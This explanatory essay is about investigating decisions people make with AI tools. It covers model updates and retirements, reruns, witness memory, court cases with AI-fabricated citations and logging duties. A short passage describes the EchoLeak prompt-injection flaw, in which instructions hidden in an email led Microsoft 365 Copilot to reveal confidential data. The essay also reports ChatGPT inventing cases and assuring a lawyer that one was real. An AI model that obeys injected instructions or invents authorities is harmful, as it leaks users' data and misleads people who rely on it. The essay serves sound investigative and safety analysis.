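A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers easier to read and less often too long, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements. The change applied in ChatGPT and in the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI was also removing Canvas, a side panel for editing text and code, from this model, so the user's screen could change along with the answers.

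An update may also reach only some users. On 29 October, OpenAI made GPT-6's answers in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for users on its Free and Go plans, but left the main GPT-6 model unchanged on the Plus and Pro plans. Two colleagues who truthfully told an investigator that they had used GPT-6 that week could have used different versions.

Companies that use the API can often avoid such surprises by requesting a dated version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The short name without a date is only an alias for a dated model, as one user explains in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Other names are meant to point to different models over time. CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5* reports that developers could reach the new model as "chat-latest", but it is hard to tell from that name which model answered on a given day.

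Routing creates a similar problem, because one label can cover several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a user who selects GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at most settings but GPT-6 Astra at "Pro". When subscribers to the $200 plan use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6. When OpenAI released GPT-6, it moved users who had selected "Latest" to that model. The same default setting can also give different accounts different models. OpenAI warned in its release notes (2026) that some Plus and Pro users of ChatGPT Work might get GPT-6.1 Terra while others got GPT-6.1 Sol.

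Developers eventually withdraw models altogether. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex but kept it in the API, as it had announced in September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. At the start of December, GPT-5.5 still had no shutdown date in the API, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Someone investigating a decision made with GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT could therefore still send the model a request, but it would go through the API, without the instructions, memory and search results that ChatGPT might have added.

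When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. An investigator who reopened one of them and repeated a question would get an answer from a different model, even though it appeared in the same conversation as the original.

An API request for a retired model may fail or go to another model. Once OpenAI shuts a model down, a request for it returns an error. Google instead redirects requests for some models. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) gives 1 December 2026 as the date from which requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An investigator who gets an error can tell that the old model is gone, but could easily mistake a redirected request for a successful rerun.

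### What developers promise to keep

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model from the API, and three months for specialised variants. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and it can shorten any of these periods over safety or compliance concerns. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, but OpenAI's policy does not commit it to preserving the model.

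Models can disappear from ChatGPT sooner. OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol there on 9 July 2026 and set its retirement for 23 December, five and a half months later. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes the company's general rule of retiring models "two generations back" and using the computing power for newer ones. An accident investigation can easily take longer than five and a half months. The NTSB took more than a year and a half to report on the Royal Majesty.

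Anthropic has made a stronger promise about preservation. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to calculate its scores. The promise also covers models that Anthropic deploys for significant internal use from then on. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (November 2025) that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

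Anthropic still ends public access to its models because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in proportion to the number offered. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights, so it could run a retired model again, but the commitment gives outside investigators no right to request this. The weights also don't record the instructions or documents used to produce a particular answer.

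An employer can avoid depending on such promises by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. The developer cannot withdraw that copy, but the employer has to keep it after switching to a newer model.

### Changed surroundings

A user's question may be only a small part of the text a model works from. The application can add passages from documents, web pages, results from connected tools, and instructions the user never sees. Changing any of this text changes the scores, even if the question and the model stay the same.

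In an invented example, staff at an insurance company use an AI assistant that answers questions by looking up policy documents. A clerk asks whether a policy covers storm damage to a fence. The assistant finds the policy and answers yes, so the clerk approves the claim. But an amendment has removed cover for fences, and nobody has added it to the document store. When the company discovers the mistake, an employee uploads the amendment. An investigator then asks the assistant the same question, gets the answer no, and may wrongly suspect that the clerk misread the screen. The employee had a good reason to correct the document store, but did not keep a copy of the old version, so the investigator cannot reproduce the answer that the clerk relied on.

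Tools that search the web depend on material that neither the employer nor the AI developer controls. it-daily's *Easing Compute Capacity Constraints* quotes OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT can show live job listings from sites such as Indeed and Upwork. The company that posted a listing can take it down as soon as it fills the job, and repeating the search would then return different results.

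Hidden instructions can change just as easily. OpenAI lets business customers create custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. In October 2026 it stopped affected Enterprise customers from creating new ones, but they could still edit any they had not yet moved to a newer system. An employee could therefore correct an instruction after a bad answer, and the custom GPT would keep its name. OpenAI also planned to shut down its storage service for reusable prompts on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own software. A company would need dated copies of its instructions to know which ones applied on the day of a failure.

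### The user's own state

Answers can also depend on who is asking. According to Quartz (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant can use a person's past chats, uploaded files and Gmail to personalise its replies. CIO&Leader gives the example of someone who told ChatGPT last month that they live in Mumbai. When they ask for restaurants, ChatGPT can take this into account without being told again. An investigator who types the same question into another account might get restaurants in a different city.

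Quartz also describes a display that shows which stored information shaped a reply. This could help an investigator, but the user can delete or correct outdated information. Doing so is sensible after a bad answer, but it changes the conditions for a rerun. People who receive a shared link to the conversation do not see the stored information, so the link alone may leave out the reason for the answer.

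The model's input also includes the conversation. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, some systems compress the earlier parts of a long conversation into a summary. 9to5Mac describes a feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep separate notes in Codex so that it does not have to compress accumulated details repeatedly. When a system does rely on a summary, the model may not receive a detail that is still visible in the full conversation on the user's screen. Pasting the full conversation into a new session would restore that detail and could produce a better answer than the user originally got.

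Personal settings affect both the answer and how it looks. GPT-6 users in ChatGPT can choose how much the model thinks before answering, and they can reduce the visual elements in its replies. According to OpenAI's help page, a response may also begin while ChatGPT is still thinking, and more detail follows. Someone in a hurry might act on the opening lines before an important qualification appears. The order in which the text appeared could then matter as much as the final wording when reconstructing the decision.

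### When an exact rerun is possible

Some AI systems have fewer of these problems. A fixed classifier puts an input into a category or gives it a score, such as the chance that an X-ray shows a fracture. It does not draw words at random, and its whole input may be a single image. If the hospital kept the image and the supplier kept that version of the classifier, an engineer could run it again and get the same score. This is because the same calculation on the same data can give identical results each time, as it did in Thinking Machines Lab's repeated multiplications.

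Ideally, the engineer would also use the same hardware, software and batch size, because any of these can affect rounding. A tiny difference in the score would matter only if the score was very close to the cut-off between two categories.

If the pharmacist's tool was a fixed system of this kind, an investigator could enter the antibiotic's trade name again and see whether the green line appeared again. But the investigator would first have to confirm that the supplier had not changed the tool. The insurance clerk's form reader looked the same after its supplier replaced the model behind it.

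Saving only the weights or only the conversation would not guarantee that a language model produces the same output again. An exact rerun would have to remove all four causes of variation at once, and the user, the employer and the developer each hold only some of what this requires. It is much easier to keep a captured output, which is a record, made at the time, of what the system showed the person.

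| Cause | What someone would have to save | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The temperature and seed, the hardware and software versions, and the batch sizes (unless the software already used a fixed order of addition) | The developer, or the employer if it runs the model itself |
| A changed or withdrawn model | The weights of the exact version, and a record of which model answered | The developer, or the employer if it runs the model itself; an employer using the API may also have a record of the model's name |
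| Changed surroundings | Dated copies of the hidden instructions, the retrieved documents and web pages, and the results from connected tools | The employer for its own instructions, documents and tools; the developer for its hidden instructions and built-in search |
| The user's own state | The conversation as the model received it, including any summary, and the stored memories and settings at that time | The user can often see the conversation, memories and settings; the developer, or the employer if it built the application, holds the text sent to the model |

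## How can the decision be reconstructed when the output cannot?

To explain a decision, an investigator needs to know what the person saw at the time, but rerunning the AI system shows only what it produces now. In the invented example of the storm-damaged fence, after an employee uploaded the missing policy amendment, the AI assistant stopped giving the answer the insurance clerk had relied on. If the clerk pasted the original answer into the claim file, the investigator can still see what she read.

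Reproducing the output exactly would be of limited use in reconstructing the decision. If the company restored the old documents, model and settings, and the assistant produced its original answer word for word, the investigator would still not know whether the clerk had read past the first line or what her experience with the assistant had led her to expect.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how well they usually establish what the person saw and did.

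| Evidence | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Captured output | What the system showed the person | The person may not have read or understood all of it |
| 2. Developer and employer logs | What the system sent, which model sent it, and when the person acted | The screen may have looked different, and the company may have deleted the logs |
| 3. Traces in later work | What text the person had and used, and how often staff overrode the tool | People edit what they paste |
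| 4. Colleagues' ordinary practice | What was normal with the same tool | This person may have worked differently |
| 5. Interviews | Goals, knowledge and focus of attention | People forget, and they misjudge their own reasons |
| 6. Reruns | What the system can produce today | The configuration may have changed |

The ranking of these sources of evidence depends on the question. An interview is a poor way to recover the wording of an answer, but it may be the only way to learn what the clerk was trying to do that afternoon. A rerun would rank near the top for a fixed classifier that engineers can still run exactly as before.

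Logs rank below captured outputs because an application can send text that the person never sees. An answer may run past the bottom of the window, or its sources may be hidden behind a button. Logs are very good evidence of timing, though. If the clerk approved the claim four seconds after a 300-word answer arrived, she can't have read all of it, even if she now remembers doing so. But logs can be hard to get in time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing.

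Documents written later often preserve part of an output. If a letter to the policyholder contains a sentence from the assistant, the clerk had that sentence by the date of the letter. Successive drafts can also show what she changed, and so which parts she had read closely enough to correct.

Override rates, the share of a tool's suggestions that staff reject, are evidence of how staff usually respond to the tool. A low rate is hard to interpret by itself, since the tool may have been right. Suppose auditors find 30 wrong answers that the assistant gave to the clerk's team. If staff accepted 28 of them, the clerk's decision was normal for the team. If staff rejected 25, the investigator should find out what the clerk's colleagues noticed that she did not.

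### A framework for the AI system, but not for its user

Ezell and colleagues wrote their framework for incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers. They sort the possible causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, its standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools.
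- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use, such as an unclear request, a tool that was unavailable or a web page with false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act properly. The word "cognitive" is only a label for faults that people can observe in the agent's behaviour. Ezell and colleagues do not assume that an agent thinks as a human does.

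The groups give an investigator rival explanations to test. If the fence amendment was missing from the document store, the cause was contextual. If the assistant retrieved the amendment but overlooked it, the cause was a cognitive error. If the scaffolding cut off the end of a long document before it reached the model, the cause was a system factor. An investigator could tell which of these happened from a log of the retrieved documents and the text that reached the model.

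Ezell and colleagues say investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system, access to the system, and details of the tools it used. They want incident reports to give the exact model version and any non-sensitive settings, such as the temperature and seed. They also value the written reasoning that some models produce before answering, but warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

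Ezell and colleagues illustrate the framework with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and get Copilot to reveal confidential data. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request or had recognized the difference and complied anyway. They would need logs and reasoning traces to find out.

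The EchoLeak attack required no action by the user, so there was no human decision to explain. Most of the framework also leaves out the user's decision to rely on an output. In it, users write prompts, report problems and can supply details of their own settings. The activity logs would include the results that the application returned to them, but the framework does not cover what users expected, what else they were doing or why they accepted the result. This gap is curious because Ezell and colleagues modelled their approach on methods for studying human error. One of these, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System used in aviation, covers supervision and working conditions as well as the final unsafe act.

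An investigator could therefore complete every part of the framework for the fence claim and still not know why the clerk approved it. The framework would need a fourth group of factors about the user, covering what appeared on the screen and in what form, what the person knew of the tool's past mistakes, what other work needed attention, and whether anything observable gave a reason to check. Applying the agent's four cognitive errors to the human instead would be a mistake. "The clerk failed to observe the missing amendment" attributes an error to the clerk without explaining the approval.

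### What reruns can show

Suppose an AI tool gives a particular bad output once in 1,000 requests. If an investigator reruns the request 200 times, there is an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that the output never appears. If staff have made 3,000 such requests, there is a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) that at least one of them received it. The investigator would need about 3,000 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

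Investigators examine a request because something went wrong, so an output that is rare among all requests may be common among the ones they investigate. If the clerk reports an answer that nobody can reproduce, its rarity is therefore a poor reason to doubt her.

How much 200 clean reruns should lower confidence in a witness's account depends on how often the tool would give the bad output if the account were true. In the table, the investigator starts out 80% confident in the account, and the tool is assumed never to give that output if the account is wrong. The last column also assumes a 50% chance that an update has removed the fault since the incident.

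| How often the tool gave the bad output, if the witness is right | Chance of 200 clean reruns with the same configuration | Confidence in the witness afterwards | Confidence if an update may have removed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 77% | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 35% | 69% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.0035% | 0.01% | 67% |

Reruns that don't reproduce the fault can refute a claim that the tool "does this all the time", but only if the configuration is the same. If an update may have removed the fault, they can't refute a claim that it occurred in one run in 20 either, because they test only the current configuration. An investigator who cannot establish whether the configuration changed should put very little weight on a failure to reproduce the output.

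A rerun that reproduces the error is more informative. If the assistant wrongly approves fence claims in 30 of 200 attempts, the clerk's account becomes much more plausible, although this doesn't prove what was on her screen. At that rate, her colleagues should also have met the same mistake many times. Perhaps they corrected it without reporting it, or never noticed it.

Investigators should decide what counts as the same bad output before they try to reproduce it. Otherwise, knowing the outcome, they may count any vaguely misleading answer as a match. They should also use the wording of the original request if it survives. "Does this policy cover storm damage to a fence?" and "Are you sure this policy covers fences?" are different inputs, and an investigator who already suspects the answer is more likely to type the second.

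### What people remember about working with AI

When there is no captured output, an investigator may ask the person what the tool contributed. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can answer this in *The AI Memory Gap*. They had 184 people think of 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and were asked whether they had produced each idea and each sentence alone or with AI.

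| Who produced the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Estimated chance of correctly remembering the source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92% |
| Participant alone | With AI | 64% |
| With AI | With AI | 79% |
| With AI | Participant alone | 38% |

People were worst at remembering whose idea it was when they had put an idea from the chatbot into their own words. They were right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so they usually remembered the idea as their own. They also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

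Professionals often read an AI's answer and then write up the conclusion in their own words. A clerk who writes a claim note this way may later say, sincerely, that she reached the conclusion herself, and the investigator would then miss her reliance on the tool. The opposite mistake is also possible, since people often credited AI with their own ideas when it had only helped with the wording.

Someone might remember a single important decision better than one of forty ideas from an online experiment, but relying on a wrong output often seems unimportant at the time. The antibiotic was one of thirty orders the pharmacist handled that evening, and she had no reason to memorise what she did with it.

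Learning the outcome can also change the memory. Dekker quotes the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who observed that people who know how a tangled series of events ended remember it as leading more inevitably to that ending. After hearing about the bleed, the pharmacist might remember a doubt she never had, or remember the green line as more emphatic than it was.

### Sincere but mistaken reasons

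People can also be wrong about why they chose something, even immediately afterwards. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their choices using general beliefs about what makes a choice reasonable. If so, their explanations may be no more accurate than an observer's guess.

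Studies of choice blindness show this more dramatically. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and readily explained why they had "chosen" the rejected face, some mentioning features that only that face had. Later studies found similar effects with the taste of jam and with answers to moral questions.

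If an investigator shows the clerk a rerun and asks why she found it convincing, the clerk may give a fluent and entirely sincere explanation of an output she never saw.

These experiments do not show that people's reasons are always worthless. The choices were mostly trivial, and the stockings gave people no good reason to prefer one pair. A clerk who says she left a form unopened because the rules told her to open only flagged ones may well be right, and the investigator can check the rules. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people know a good deal about what they were attending to and what they intended. But people lack reliable knowledge of how their attention and intentions produced the choice, so their reasons are worth recording as hypotheses to test against other evidence.

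### How to ask about a decision

The first remedy is to interview the person before showing them the logs. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people also saw sentences they had never worked on. They wrongly claimed 39% of the ones about a familiar problem, even though each contained a distinctive proper name to make it easier to reject. A witness asked whether a plausible output is the one she remembers could easily make the same mistake.

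The logs can still be useful later in the interview, because they may remind her of something. The interviewer should keep her first account unchanged and record separately what she adds after seeing the logs. It also helps to explain at the start that memories and logs usually differ in places, so that a mismatch doesn't feel like a trap.

Interviewers should also ask about cues before reasons. Asking "Why did you trust the answer?" may lead the clerk to construct a justification. They should first ask what was on the screen, what she looked at first and what she did next. Roe includes questions about what information a person used, how they obtained it and what made it hard to get. She also suggests having the person break a task into three to six steps and then say which required judgment. If the clerk lists the steps of a fence claim and doesn't mention opening the policy, the investigator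 has learned something about her normal work without asking her to defend it.

Colleagues can provide a check on both the witness and the investigator. The investigator could ask ten clerks to process a set of claims with the usual display, including several outputs like the disputed one among many correct ones. The clerks should not know about the incident or which outputs are wrong. They should process the claims rather than predict what they would do, because people tend to overestimate how carefully they would check, as some pilots did before the simulated engine alert.

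Suppose eight of the ten accept an output like the one the clerk accepted. This suggests the output was convincing to people in her position, which is hard to judge for anyone who already knows it was wrong. With only ten people, though, the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The clerks also know they are being watched, so they may check more than they usually would.

### Court filings that preserve the output

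Court filings that cite cases invented by AI are easier than usual to investigate. The filing is dated and preserves the part of the output that mattered, and anyone can check whether a cited case exists. The prompt, the model version and the rest of what the lawyer saw on screen may still be lost.

The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which New York lawyers cited several non-existent cases. One of them gave the court screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and it answered yes. Few later cases show so clearly what the lawyer saw. Such cases have continued to appear, but the errors have changed. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a US appeals court observed in February 2026 that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists and still miss an invented quotation from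 it, so "did not verify" can cover different behaviour.

Judges usually describe the behaviour without explaining it. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports a 2026 fee dispute in Mississippi in which both sides filed invented citations. The judge blamed a "practice of blindly relying on technology", which doesn't explain why lawyers on both sides did the same thing.

*Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal with 21 fabricated quotations, shows how much such a phrase can leave out. Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* reports that the lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his brief, then ran it through three other AI systems, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to catch errors. He had not read the cases, but from his point of view he had checked the brief three times. He also said he did not know AI could fabricate legal authority, according to a summary by the Texas prosecutors'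 association TDCAA (2025). An interviewer would ask what kinds of errors he expected the other systems to find. The California Court of Appeal focused instead on his duty, warning that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file.

Dated records can also help test a lawyer's explanation. In *Schlichter v. Kennedy*, another district of the California Court of Appeal (2025) asked a lawyer about four citations that appeared to be AI inventions. He swore that they were volume and page number errors that arose while he was compiling material from vLex, a legal database. But he also said that he created a temporary vLex membership after the court ordered him to produce the cases. If he had no access before then, the citations could not have come from vLex. Unlike rerunning a chatbot, checking vLex's account records could show whether he had earlier access.

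### Working through one filing

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner sued the former head of Alabama's prison system. In May 2025, the official's lawyers at the firm Butler Snow filed two motions that together contained five false citations. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama describes how the lawyers explained them.

William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves added the citations, which he had taken from ChatGPT without looking them up. Cranford corrected the typing and grammar and filed the motions. Lunsford did not review the first motion. He briefly scanned the second and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes.

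The citations looked convincing. One gave a case name, *Wilson v. Jackson*, a database number, and a note that the court had found no good reason to delay questioning an imprisoned plaintiff, which was the finding needed to support the motion. No such case exists, and the number belongs to a dispute about a maritime injury. Nothing in the citation itself marked it as false, but Reeves could have discovered the problem by entering the number in the Westlaw legal database.

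Reeves told the court that he had searched for cases to support two legal points. He called his failure to verify the results "a serious error in judgment", which gives little idea of why he trusted ChatGPT. He had little reason to say more, because an explanation can sound like an excuse to a judge who is considering a punishment.

Even without the output, Reeves's earlier use of AI can help explain why he relied on it. He had used AI products since about March 2024. He had asked ChatGPT about diet, family trips and colleges, then used it at work for background on witnesses and prison policies. An invented detail can easily go unnoticed in uses like these, so his experience may have made the tool seem more reliable than it was.

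He was also looking for support for points he already believed. The firm later found real cases for both, so he was right about the law. The court refused to treat this as a mitigating factor, because doing so would tempt lawyers "who are already confident in their legal conclusion" to use AI without checking. The same confidence may help explain what he did, since finding a citation can seem like a formality to someone who is sure of the legal point.

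When Reeves revised the second motion, he had used ChatGPT for this purpose once before, and nobody had yet objected. The first motion, with four of the false citations, went to the court on 7 May, and the prisoner's lawyers did not challenge it until 15 May. Reeves returned his revisions to the second motion at about 2:45 a.m. on Sunday 11 May. The hour suggests that he may have been tired, but it does not show when he did the search.

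In June 2023, the firm warned all its lawyers, including Reeves, by email that AI output can look "perfectly researched and logical" and still be completely wrong. It required written permission and full checks for using such tools in legal research. Reeves said he knew about the limits on AI use. He may have remembered the warning and gone ahead anyway, or he may not have thought of it while revising, just as several pilots in the diversion study did not think of the problem of diverted traffic.

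Cranford and Lunsford faced a different decision, because they were relying on Reeves and neither knew that the citations came from an AI system. Cranford said he did not normally check citations his supervisors added. Reeves's additions appeared as tracked changes in the first motion and as plain text in the second. Cranford checked neither set, so the lack of marking in the second motion is unlikely to be the main reason he missed the errors. Lunsford said the group expected whoever added a citation to make sure it was accurate, and that supervisors usually took citations from earlier briefs. The firm's general counsel told the court that the firm needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify what they sign, even when it comes from someone senior. This supports their account of the ordinary practice.

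Some of the testimony still needs checking. In his written declaration, Lunsford called it "rare" for Reeves to add citations as a supervisor, but at the hearing he said there were "a lot of occasions" when one of them did so. The frequency matters because Cranford would have had much more experience of accepting such additions without trouble if they were common. Old drafts with tracked changes could show which account is right. Lunsford also dated one exchange of drafts to 18 May, six days after the firm filed the motion. Cranford's date of 11 May fits the other records, so Lunsford's was probably a slip, but it shows that even a sworn account written about a week later can contain an impossible date.

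Butler Snow then paid another law firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. Its 28 reviewers found no other fabricated citations. This fits Reeves's statement that he had used a public chatbot for citations only in these two motions, but does not prove it, because a real case that ChatGPT had found would have passed the check. The result also suggests that Cranford's habit of trusting his supervisors' citations had not let fabricated ones into filings before.

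The findings can be sorted by how well the evidence supports them:

| Status | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Established | The five citations were false, and Reeves took them from ChatGPT without checking them | The filed motions, searches by the court and the prisoner's lawyers, and Reeves's admission |
| Established | The firm had warned its lawyers, and Reeves knew that it limited AI use | The firm's email and Reeves's testimony |
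| Established | Nobody had challenged the first motion when Reeves revised the second | The dates of the court filings and drafts |
| Probable | Cranford and Lunsford accepted the citations because Reeves had added them | Their testimony, which the general counsel's statement supports |
| Probable | Reeves saw the citations as support for points he already considered settled | His description of the searches and the real cases found later |
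| Probable | Reeves had not made a habit of using ChatGPT for citations | His testimony and the check of 2,400 citations |
| Unknowable unless the chat survives | The exact prompts, the model version and any caution that came with the answers | No other record could supply them |
| Unknowable | Whether Reeves thought of the firm's warning while he was using ChatGPT | Only his memory, which the outcome may have changed |

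If Reeves's account still has the chat, it could show that ChatGPT advised him to verify the cases, or that he had asked whether they were real. Either would change the explanation of why he trusted them. Asking ChatGPT for the same cases today would not show whether either happened in the original chat.

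## What has to be recorded before a failure?

A saved copy of Matthew Reeves's chat with ChatGPT would show much of what remains unknown about the Alabama court filing. Saving it would have taken almost no effort, but he had no particular reason to do so at the time. Organisations have the same problem with every AI output their staff use, because they have to choose what to record before anyone knows which decisions will need explaining.

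### A minimum record

An item is worth recording if a different entry could lead an investigator to explain the decision differently. Goals, knowledge and attention each include a few such items.

To reconstruct what a person knew, an investigator needs the output as it appeared on screen, including any warnings and sources, not just the text the application sent. The record should also show what the person had heard about the tool in training and in notices about known faults. A pharmacist whose employer warned her last week that the tool misses trade names is in a different position from one who has heard only praise.

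To help show what a person was paying attention to, the record needs to include when the output appeared, how long it stayed open and what other work was waiting. This evidence is indirect, since an open window does not prove that anyone was looking at it. An eye-tracker would measure attention more directly but would be far more intrusive. Timing alone can still rule out some explanations.

To show what people's goals were, the record needs to include the targets and instructions in force on the day of the decision, including informal ones. If a manager had just emailed the staff about late deliveries, that email may help explain the decision more than the written policy does.

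The record also needs to identify the configuration. Besides the model version and settings, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep change logs for each new version, the versions of connected tools, and the state of those tools before and after use. These details may not make an exact rerun possible, but they would show whether the configuration has changed since the incident, which determines how much investigators can conclude from a rerun.

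Much of this information seldom changes, so an employer can keep one dated copy of each policy, training slide and hidden instruction. Each record then needs only a reference to the version in force. Employers should probably not ask people to type their reasons, because that would add work to every routine decision and people are often wrong about their reasons.

### One decision on record

The pharmacist's approval of the antibiotic might have left the following record. The times, dates and version numbers are invented, like the rest of the case.

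| Part | Item | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Output as displayed | Green line, "no interaction found"; no warnings or sources; screen image attached | AI tool |
| Knowledge | What the hospital had told her | Training slides of 2 February, which do not mention unrecognised names; no fault notices since | Training records |
| Attention | Time on screen | Appeared at 19:42:07; she approved the order at 19:42:11 | AI tool and prescribing system |
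| Attention | Other demands | 30 orders waiting; telephone call from the children's ward, 19:40 to 19:44 | Prescribing and telephone systems |
| Goals | Targets | Evening doses due on the wards by 20:30; manager's email of 1 October about late doses | Staff notices |
| Goals | Instructions | March policy: confirm the tool's answer in the drug reference | Policy archive |
| Configuration | Input | Blood thinner: recognised; antibiotic, under a trade name: not recognised | AI tool's log |
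| Configuration | Version | Software 3.4; drug-name list of 12 January; fixed rules, so no temperature or seed | AI tool's log |

An investigator who compared the tool's log with the screen image could see within minutes, without a rerun, that the green line had appeared for an unrecognised name. The times also limit what anyone can claim about her attention. Four seconds is long enough to read three words, but she was on the telephone and can't have thought about them for long. The record doesn't show whether she remembered the March policy.

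The same record would also help someone who only wanted to blame her, since it shows that she gave her approval in four seconds and did not follow a policy. Staff are therefore likely to care who can open such records and what they can use them for.

### What aviation records, and who may hear it

Airliners carry separate recorders for the aircraft and the crew. The flight data recorder stores measurements from the aircraft, typically for the last 17 to 25 hours, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). A car's event data recorder may store as little as 30 seconds. Flight and car data recorders both overwrite their oldest data, which causes little trouble when a crash is obvious at once. A wrong AI output can go unnoticed for months, so its record has to last longer.

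The cockpit voice recorder captures what the pilots said to each other, which can be the best evidence of what they had noticed and what they were trying to do. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the NTSB may not publish any part of a cockpit recording, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when most of the other factual reports become public. The NTSB's *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal* confirms that the ban on releasing recordings also applies to freedom-of-information requests.

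People who sue after an accident can't normally obtain the recording either. Under a separate section of Title 49, a judge may give them access only after reviewing the recording in private and deciding that the party could not get a fair trial without it. The judge must then limit its use to that case and seal it if it becomes evidence. No part of an NTSB report may be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident.

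Congress limited the publication of cockpit recordings in 1982. In 2000 it extended the limits to video and to recordings of drivers, train crews and others who operate surface vehicles. The limits have lasted, which suggests that investigators can use sensitive recordings without making them public, but does not show that pilots talk as freely as they would without a microphone. The limits restrict the NTSB and the parties to lawsuits, but do not cover what an employer may do with its own recordings. That gap would be serious for AI records, because the employer usually holds them.

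### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a similar recorder for robots, the "ethical black box". *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says the device would record all relevant data, including the internal state of the robot's ethical governor, the software that checks planned actions against ethical rules. An investigator could then find out why the robot made a wrong decision. The paper left open what data to record, how often and over what period, and how to keep the data private.

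*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for recording a robot's sensor data, the commands to its moving parts and its control decisions. The black box can be software instead of a separate device. The draft is meant for investigating near misses as well as accidents.

The team has also rehearsed investigations. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out an accident in which one of them wore a powered upper-body frame. Other volunteers, playing the investigators, interviewed the person who had the accident and the witnesses, then considered the testimony alongside the black box data.

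Such rehearsals can test the procedure, but they reveal little about how frank witnesses would be if their jobs were at stake. The black box covers only the robot, so the investigators had to interview people to learn what they had seen and expected. When someone uses an AI tool at a desk, much of what they see is on a screen, and the employer could record it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and incident reports for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and systems connected with the safety of products covered by Annex I. A general chatbot that an employee uses at work may fall outside both groups. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Ezell and colleagues note that providers of AI with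 systemic risk, a category for the most capable general-purpose models, must also report serious incidents. The table lists the duties for high-risk systems.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
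| 26 | Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities | The same dates |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably later in practice |

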